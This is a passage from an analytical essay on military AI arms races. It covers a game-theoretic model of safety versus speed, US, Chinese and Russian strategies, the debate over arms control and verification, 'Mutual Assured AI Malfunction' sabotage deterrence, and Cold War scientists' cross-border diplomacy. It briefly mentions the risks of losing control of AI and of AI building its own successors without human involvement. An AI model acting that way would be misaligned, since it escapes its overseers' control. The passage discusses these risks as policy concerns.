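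- **Enmity**, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins, so every precaution costs speed.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but too much safety would tempt the follower to overtake. If the leader's safety effort is s, its AI works with probability s. A follower that lets the leader win gets 1 − e if the AI works, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the less capable follower must cut its safety effort below the leader's by slightly more than the gap in capability, so its expected payoff from winning is just under s − gap.

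The follower stays behind as long as overtaking is worth no more than losing:

s − gap ≤ s(1 − e)

Taking s from both sides leaves −gap ≤ −se, or s ≤ gap/e. The leader chooses the highest value that satisfies this, and safety effort can't exceed 1, so

s = min(1, gap/e)

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety effort is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The follower abandons all precautions and still loses. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety effort is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety effort to just below 0.3, but winning would then be worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by trying to win.

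| Gap in capability | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.4 | Risk at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Close contests between bitter rivals are the most dangerous. Governments can't do much about how close a contest is, but they may be able to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

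They also found, to their surprise, that knowing more can increase the risk. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the risk is 42%.

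A team that knows nothing has to weigh a cut in safety against every gap that might exist, and with most of them the cut would make no difference to who wins. Once each team knows its own strength, the weak ones gamble. But the stronger team wins, so a reckless winner requires both to be weak. When everyone's strength is public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind, and close rivals are more common than pairs of weak ones. (There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill counts for little compared with taking risks, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

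This seems to contradict the argument that secrecy makes an arms race worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, largely resolve the conflict. They rebuilt the model for two states trying to field a powerful and dangerous military technology, and they added luck, so that the state in front will probably win but may not. When states know each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions drastically if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. One of their examples of the harm done by ignorance is the Manhattan Project, which was driven by fear of a German bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he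 known that the Germans would fail.

### From laboratories to armies

The 80% is not a forecast for armed forces, because the model differs from their situation in several ways.

In the model, teams race to a finish line and the smallest lead wins everything, whereas armed forces buy many systems over many years and keep changing them. Scharre says that a year's lead in AI is of no use to an organisation that is five years behind in adopting it. If so, generals have much less reason to cut corners than the teams in the model, and his argument about adoption weakens his own warning about safety. He can reply that officials who are convinced that speed wins will act as though small leads were decisive, whether or not they are.

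In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but for an army they also make weapons more reliable and so more effective. Horowitz and colleagues call safety "another way of saying effectiveness". In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. After the second, as CNAS recounts, the military in effect took the system out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A force that fields a weapon too early may lose the use of it. This gives armies a strong incentive to take precautions in peacetime, but a weaker one in war, when delays also lead to deaths.

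Other differences make the military case worse. In the original model only the winner's precautions matter, but two rival armies will both field their weapons, and an accident by either could start a fight. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Armstrong and colleagues also left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, as countries at war may.

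A wide gap may not even be safer than a narrow one. In an earlier model by Stafford and others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high, presumably because a state that is far behind can only win by gambling. The simplest finding, that hostility makes people less careful, carries over best.

### The remedies they prefer

Scharre's first priority is for governments to test their own systems better, because they can do this without any other country's consent. In 2019 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, reported to Congress that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre wants governments to fund testing, discuss it publicly and stop talking about an arms race.

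Horowitz and Scharre set out a longer list of confidence-building measures for CNAS in 2021, with the drawbacks of each. Governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do, and they could agree on common testing standards. This fits the model fairly well, because there the risk rises when governments know a rival's capability, not when they know its precautions. The drawback is that good standards would help an enemy build weapons that work, and each government would have to decide whether it would rather face reliable enemy weapons or accident-prone ones.

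They also propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, with notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps a hotline. Its great advantage is that it does not require anyone to inspect software, since a Chinese captain can see how close an American drone boat comes without reading its code. One possible rule is that autonomous craft fire only if fired on. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued in 2020 for measures of this kind, including on military AI. But the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, and the incidents continued. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such an agreement is for tense periods of peace, when neither side wants a war, and not for war itself.

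Two related ideas look weaker. States could mark autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals, but a rival would have to believe the markings. They could also keep such craft out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are disputed, and a government may feel that staying out weakens its claim to them.

States have tried codes of conduct more than any other remedy. The Biden administration issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed that summit's main document, and about as many endorsed the next one in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries did so at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that neither the United States nor China was among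 them. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, describes an American shift from multilateral leadership towards isolationism. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to carry on regardless. That could help those countries use AI more carefully, but it would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China.

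Scharre, who wrote a framework for AI arms control with Megan Lamberth, considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power supports one. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested narrower limits. One would keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, and another would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target objects such as radars and tanks. He thinks armies have less need for weapons that target people. There is also a moral difference, because a soldier can climb out of a tank and run away but can't stop being a person. He would also like armed forces to build in "circuit breakers" that limit how far an autonomous system can go before a person has to act for it to continue.

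### Whether the name matters

Supporters of a treaty can accept Scharre's definition and keep most of their case, because a harmful dynamic needs restraint whatever scholars call it. The swarms Altmann and Sauer describe would be just as likely to trigger each other if they had cost 1% of the budget. Wallace's test may even be unsuited to software, since an army could hand more and more decisions to machines it already owns without any unusual rise in spending.

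Scharre concedes much of this. He thinks armed forces could end up in an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey that keep evolving to outrun each other and gain nothing. Altmann and Sauer worry about the same pressure for speed. Scharre admitted in the interview that he does not know how anyone would put a speed limit on war. Better testing would not solve this problem, because weapons that work perfectly could still be too fast for people to follow.

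His strongest remaining reason for avoiding the phrase is that officials use it to justify speeding up, though campaigners mean it as a call for restraint. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China" and concluded that the Pentagon had to move faster.

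## The case that the race must be won before it is limited

In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Hegseth told his commanders to treat military AI as a race, a term Scharre rejects. He said it would be one "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". People who share his view disagree about whether limits will ever be worth having, but they agree that a country that stops to negotiate while its rival is level or ahead is likely to lose.

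### Washington

Hegseth's strategy treats delay as the main danger. To avoid it, he accepts the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intended. He wants the forces to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in statute, and his list of possible barriers includes testing and certification. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of his seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

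In the published text, Hegseth names no rival country and refers only to adversaries. He attributes the race to the pace of innovation in America's own private sector. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumes a race instead of arguing that there is one. The objection is fair, though one would not expect a six-page order to make that argument.

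Hegseth says a little more about the rivals in his speeches. At a SpaceX site in Texas, he said that the United States "must win" the competition for technological supremacy, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. The Blaze's *Unleashing the warfighter* quotes him complaining that the Pentagon had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said he hopes to establish it by October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, he concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that it matters more to have a system built to adapt. He sought dominance "for decades to come".

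The same month, several heads of AI companies called for slower AI development. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, answered that the United States must not lose this race, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a slowdown would give adversaries an opening. Meanwhile, its own oversight has fallen behind. The office that has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

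*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), written outside the government, makes a fuller argument. It gives several reasons why AI will be central to military power. No headquarters can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day without it. Only defences that use AI can react fast enough to stop 10,000 drones that also use it. Cheap chips let each drone carry its own software, so jamming its radio link no longer disables it. And a weapon with nobody aboard can be smaller, cheaper and disposable.

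Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker with stakes in many AI companies, is much less confident than Hegseth about America's military position. He describes the American military as increasingly crippled by obsolete, expensive, crewed weapons. China makes far more drones and has fewer old forces to protect, but it has not fought a war since 1979, so it lacks battlefield data for training its software.

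### Beijing and Moscow

Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into stages. In mechanised warfare, armies compete with engines and armour. In "informatised" warfare, they compete with sensors and networks that show commanders what is happening. The next stage is "intelligentised" warfare, in which software interprets this information, proposes or takes action, and directs unmanned weapons. The side with better algorithms can then act before the other understands its situation. Chinese military writers often add that the enemy commander's judgment becomes a target, to be overloaded or deceived.

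China said in its 2019 defence white paper that this kind of war was approaching. In 2020 the Communist Party's leaders called for the armed forces to pursue mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together. In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

The official reasons combine fear with opportunity. The white paper says the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces and risked technological surprise, and it accuses the United States of seeking absolute military superiority. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then headed the military's science and technology commission, saw AI as a rare chance to "overtake on the curve", a phrase from motor racing. The United States has decades of experience with aircraft carriers and submarines that China can't quickly match. If AI makes some of that experience obsolete,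 China has less to lose. According to FPRI, the state pursues this chance by running special projects and competitions, turning the civilian AI that emerges into military equipment, and spreading it through contracts and experiments.

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China also warned of miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability, and asked states not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. A country that thinks it is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to hold back. The warning may still be sincere, since a government can fear both losing a race and what the race will cause.

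Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia's more recent case is based on the war in Ukraine. Defence minister Andrei Belousov proposed a separate branch for unmanned systems in December 2024, some months after Ukraine set up its own. In June 2025 Putin said Russia was forming the branch and told officials to do it quickly, so that lessons from the front would spread through the army.

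Ferguson thinks Russia is in the worst position of any major power. Roughly a million people left within months of the invasion of Ukraine, many of them highly skilled, and the country lags in chips, data centres and AI models. If he is right, Russian leaders have little hope of winning the race and more reason to fear that another country will.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning is nearly interchangeable between the three capitals. In its best form it goes like this:

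1. A lead in military AI may be decisive, so coming second could be a disaster.
2. The rival will not stop, whatever we do.
3. An agreement would bind only the side that obeys it.
4. Limits are therefore worth negotiating, if at all, only from a position of strength.

Ferguson defends the claim about a decisive lead by rejecting the idea that drones favour small countries. He expects a few enormous forces to displace today's improvised ones, much as a few giant firms took over the early internet. But he also expects many second-tier powers to acquire significant AI-driven drone forces, because the parts and the open models are already widely available. Both could happen, and the leader would then have something more like ordinary military superiority than the power to dictate terms. Still, the argument doesn't require certainty, because a government that sees a one-in-ten chance of a decisive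 breakthrough may refuse to be second.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) offer a more interesting defence of the claim that the rival will not stop. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they adopt the strategist Colin Gray's idea that arms races are about politics. They argue that China buys weapons because it wants a different world order and control of Taiwan. In Richardson's equations, this means that China's grievance term is large and its reaction term is small, so American restraint would slow Chinese arming very little. This seriously challenges supporters of a treaty, who assume that each side arms largely because the other does.

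The claim also creates a problem for the people who make it, because if Beijing barely reacts to American weapons, it is unclear why more of them would bring it to the negotiating table. Perhaps pressure can lead a government to bargain without changing what it builds. Dodge and Hochberg avoid the problem because they do not want a negotiation at any point. They want Washington to deny China the necessary technology and go as fast as it can.

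### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think China favours international limits on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored it. Second, China is behind in the strongest models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

They also think nobody could detect cheating on a limit. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing to count that distinguishes the two uses. Ferguson adds that inspections would expose secrets and help each side build cyberweapons against the other's systems.

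Dodge and Hochberg's first historical analogy is with the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it tanks and military aircraft. Germany cheated on a large scale, and in the 1920s it secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union. But the limits applied to Germany as a defeated power, not to Britain or France. The treaty therefore did not restrain an honest side while a dishonest one armed, which is what the two fear from an AI treaty. It may have encouraged complacency, but Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act.

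The Soviet analogy is closer, because the Cold War limits bound both sides. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best example for their case, and they might have made more use of it, because what happened is almost exactly what they predict for AI. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever known.

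The convention had no inspections, however, and monitoring did expose cheating on the nuclear treaties. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors watching. Washington later accused Russia of breaking that treaty with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that improved monitoring, through each side's own surveillance and joint verification, supported the nuclear treaties. Even Ferguson, who thinks AI arms control unwise, calls the Cold War system as a whole "remarkably successful".

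The Soviet record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg's. A rival may well cheat where it expects to get away with it, so the argument from cheating is only as strong as the claim that military AI cannot be checked.

Their remedy somewhat weakens their claim that computing power is not amenable to inspections or ceilings. They want the United States and its allies to control who gets advanced chips, cloud services and chip-making machines, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. They also admit that the present controls can be evaded. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. A system that could reliably keep chips out of China would be some way towards one that could count them for a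 treaty. But a count would not show what the chips are doing, and a treaty would need Beijing's consent, which export controls do not.

### Strength and the moment to negotiate

The main objection to winning the race before limiting it is that both sides can adopt the same rule. Suppose the United States will negotiate only when it is at least 10 points ahead on some scale of military AI, and China has the same requirement. They can't both be ahead at once, so talks never start, and whichever side is behind always has a reason to speed up.

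"Strength" can also mean being safe from defeat. If each side will negotiate as long as it is no more than 10 points behind, both are willing whenever L is between −10 and 10. This rule requires only rough parity, while the earlier one requires dominance, though the two sound alike in a speech. Hegseth's "dominance on the battlefield for decades to come" and Liu's hope of overtaking both fit the earlier rule.

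The usual reply is that Cold War limits followed build-ups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Limits did follow build-ups, but the timing is better evidence for parity than for victory as the route to them. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. Moscow refused and built its own bomb. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after a build-up in which the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in the number of launchers.

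A better case for negotiating from strength comes from the 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe, and NATO began deploying American missiles in reply in 1983. Soviet negotiators then walked out of arms talks. Four years later the Soviet Union agreed to abolish the whole class of weapon, and it gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power was a major reason for the change, but the American missiles very likely played some part.

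Missiles with several warheads show how the same approach can fail. The United States deployed them in 1970, when the Soviet Union had none, and did not give them up in the 1972 agreement. The Soviet Union deployed its own within about five years. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the decade American planners were worried about the safety of their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of such missiles more carefully. A lead in software could disappear even faster, because software is so easily copied.

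A country might also reduce its need to win the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see serious danger in the expectation that the first state with human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the United States' AI industry more resilient, partly through measures modelled on those that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

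### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a lead could be decisive but doubt that rivals would let any country gain one. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rather than with drones. If only one state had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons that neutralized its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not trust its promises to behave well, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

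A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would begin by spying, then covertly damage the rival's models or training runs, then openly attack its data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. An attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite such attacks because the necessary data centres are too large and hot to hide easily. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, "The Manhattan Trap", a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to reach a related conclusion. They argue that racing to superintelligence defeats itself because it raises the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

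The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore think MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Their main red line is AI that develops its own successors without human involvement. They present MAIM as a route to agreement, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let others verify that its project is harmless. This would at least avoid waiting for a moment that never comes, because each side would have leverage over the other without having to win first.

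Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state facing the threat of sabotage may as well continue, because it loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and the state has a 20% chance of finishing before the saboteurs succeed. If a sabotaged state loses only its programme, continuing has an expected value of 20. To deter the state, failure must bring further losses of more than 25, since an 80% chance of losing 25 cancels out that 20. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that persisted would have to spend heavily on protection and would face further escalation. That could be enough, but the deterrent would then come largely from the risk of a wider conflict.

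The saboteurs would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake normal work for one and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that their proposals for transparency would reduce it. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for a response, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years.

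Better defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

The precedents are not very reassuring either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of those targets could retaliate on the scale China or the United States could, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme, and five months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

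Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja also want more than threats. They would leave some red lines vague at first and clarify them through detailed talks between governments. Those talks would require people on both sides who can agree on what a dangerous project looks like.

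## The case that experts working across borders make restraint possible

American and Soviet physicists came to agree that missile defences should be limited, and several political scientists think this agreement did much to make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty possible. In their view, governments that fear an arms race may not know how to stop it, and they need specialists to tell them what to limit and to convince them that the other side would also gain from the limit.

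### What makes experts a community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert influence, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

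- **Values.** They agree on what is worth protecting. Physicists who opposed missile defences thought that preventing nuclear war mattered more than getting ahead.
- **Causal beliefs.** They agree on what leads to what, for example that one side's defences lead the other side to build more missiles.
- **Tests of validity.** They agree on what counts as evidence. A physicist who says that a decoy would fool a radar has to back this up with a calculation or a measurement, and colleagues in Moscow and in Massachusetts would accept the same one.
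- **Policy aims.** They apply their expertise to a common set of problems, such as limiting missile defences, because they think people will be better off for it.

Haas uses the first two to tell epistemic communities apart from other groups that try to influence policy:

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
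| **Members do not share values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

About a million people gathered in New York's Central Park in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. They shared that goal but didn't need to agree on how arms races work. Economists have similar training but don't all pursue the same cause, though Haas would count a smaller group of them, such as the followers of Keynes, as a possible epistemic community.

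He adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. Few people, including scientists, give up a cause so readily, so real groups probably fit the definition only in part.

Haas says that such a community provides consensus, which is not necessarily truth. Specialists who all believed that their country had to win an AI race could form one too, and they would push their government away from restraint. The members can all come from one country, though Haas expects a group that spans borders to have a stronger and more lasting influence.

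He argues that specialists gain this influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders usually know what they want on familiar issues, but on a new one, or after a shock has discredited the old rules, they may not know which policy would serve them, so they turn to specialists. The specialists can explain the likely results of each option, rule some out, and change a government's idea of its own interests. If they also get posts in ministries, their ideas may outlast the crisis that brought the specialists in. And if specialists in two capitals hold the same beliefs, the two governments may come to see their interests as compatible.

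### From Massachusetts to Moscow

Nuclear weapons created this kind of uncertainty. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had them, so no general knew from experience how such a war would start or whether anyone could control it. Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders had to rely on theories and models instead, and that an American epistemic community supplied them.

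In the 1950s diplomats mostly discussed disarmament, but a group of American strategists and scientists doubted that either superpower would give up its weapons. Many of them worked on an alternative at a summer study in Massachusetts in 1960, and a year later the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set it out in a book. They argued that enemies who intended to keep their weapons still had a common interest in avoiding a war neither wanted, and could agree on limits for that reason alone. The term "arms control" has had roughly this meaning since.

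John F. Kennedy, who became president in 1961, chose one of the group's members, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, as his science adviser. That September Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent staff in government. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, came to share the group's doubts about missile defense. In a September 1967 speech he explained why a shield against the Soviet Union would only provoke more missiles, but he also announced a smaller shield against China. Congress and the military had been pressing for a shield of some kind, and the experts failed to prevent one even though they had persuaded McNamara.

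American scientists used private meetings to reach the Soviet side, above all the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of that name. Scientists from both blocs attended as individuals and could say things their governments would not. Such talks between unofficial experts from rival countries, who can report to their governments, are now called track-two dialogue. At the 1964 conference in India, two American physicists presented the case against missile defences. Most of the Soviet participants, whose country was already building a defence around Moscow, rejected it.

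Three years later McNamara put the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who answered that defence was moral and attack immoral. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, also went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013).

When formal talks opened in November 1969, Soviet officials were willing to limit missile defences. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. In Adler's view, the treaty put the American group's ideas into legal form. He argues that the community began as a national one, in which Americans developed the idea among themselves, and that the idea took hold in Moscow only after the US government had adopted it.

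Some of the best evidence that the persuasion worked comes from the Soviet side. In 1983 a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, reports that the letter credited American physicists with key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The committee wanted American help at the time, so it had reason to be generous with credit. The Soviet physicists also still had to persuade the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

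### Why a shield brings more missiles

The Americans argued in Moscow that missile defences were futile, because an attacker could defeat them cheaply, and counterproductive, because they would make the other side build more missiles.

Suppose country A believes it can deter country B as long as 100 of its warheads would reach B in retaliation. B has no defences, so A keeps 100 warheads safe from attack. B then builds 500 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead, and B's engineers expect half of them to work. A can't count on any of them failing, so it plans for the worst case, in which all 500 work, and builds up to 600 warheads.

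| Share of B's interceptors that work | Warheads stopped | Warheads that reach B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 |
| Half | 250 | 350 |
| All | 500 | 100 |

If the interceptors perform as B's engineers expect, 350 warheads would now hit B in a war instead of 100. If every interceptor works, 100 would still hit B, and B would have paid for 500 interceptors. B is no better off in any row than it was without the shield.

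The futility argument depends on the fact that space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A could add hundreds of balloons for much less than B would have to spend on interceptors to shoot at them. In Jervis's terms, B would have to spend far more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar A spends on attack.

The arithmetic assumes that A can afford 500 more warheads and will insist on its 100. A poorer country might give up, and a shield against a few missiles from a small power can make more sense than one against a superpower. But the assumptions were reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union. The argument was also very useful in practice, because a Soviet physicist could check every step without trusting the American who presented it, and could then repeat it to a Soviet general as a matter of Soviet self-interest.

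### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A single treaty could be a lucky case, but Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, examined several negotiations. He asked what scientists and physicians working across the Iron Curtain had contributed to Soviet policy on nuclear testing, conventional forces and missile defence under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. The results were uneven. Under Brezhnev, the scientists could point to a treaty on missile defence, but they got neither a complete ban on nuclear tests nor an agreement to cut the armies in Europe.

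Evangelista argues that the strength of the Soviet state both hindered and helped outsiders. A few men decided everything, so outsiders had very few ways to influence decisions. But a scientist who reached one of those men could change policy quickly, without winning over a parliament or the press. As Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, both experts and the generals who disagreed with them could speak more freely.

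The monitoring of Soviet test sites in 1986 is an example of experts working across borders. Three physicists who took part, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to test new warheads, and it said nobody could verify a halt. Opponents of a test ban had long claimed that the Soviet Union could make an explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern, which the three physicists call an exaggeration.

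Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that private scientists do the checking. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested joint seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. By 9 July American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with their equipment.

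The team had good reason to think the method would work. An earthquake can hide an explosion, but explosions produce more of the higher frequencies. In September 1979 instruments in Norway recorded a strong earthquake in the Pacific that filled the band between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second. Between 3.2 and 5.2 the earthquake's signal was much weaker, and a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away, stood out as a tall spike. That explosion was about a thirtieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The instruments the team took to Kazakhstan could record even higher frequencies.

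The project's speed mattered as much as its seismology. When Velikhov briefed the Politburo, many members disliked letting Americans in when the United States offered nothing in return. Gorbachev wondered whether to go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

The effect in Washington was real but slow. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a halt to all but the smallest tests, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed another six years to win enough support in the Senate. The United States held its last test in September 1992, and in 1996 countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. That treaty is still not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. According to the three physicists, every nuclear power except North Korea has nevertheless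 complied with it since 1998.

Soviet scientists' advice on Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space may be the better evidence, because it kept one side from matching the other and so lowered the reaction term in Richardson's equations. Soviet weapons designers had their own ambitious laser projects. In 1983 Velikhov, an expert on lasers, led a critical review of them, and the American physicist Richard Garwin helped Soviet scientists understand the American plans' weaknesses. The next year a group under the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. Gorbachev told *Time* magazine in 1985 that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the following two years his government phased out most of the Soviet programmes.

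Visits could also correct exaggerated fears of the other side's weapons. In 1985 the Pentagon publicised a site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, as a laser defence against missiles. Cochran and von Hippel visited in 1989 and found a set of lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and another of 20,000 watts. The United States was then testing a laser of about a million watts. An American weapons expert who saw the visitors' photographs exclaimed, "Toys!" The Soviet government had refused Velikhov's first request to open the site, in 1987, even though the truth would have made the Soviet Union look less threatening.

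### How much credit the experts deserve

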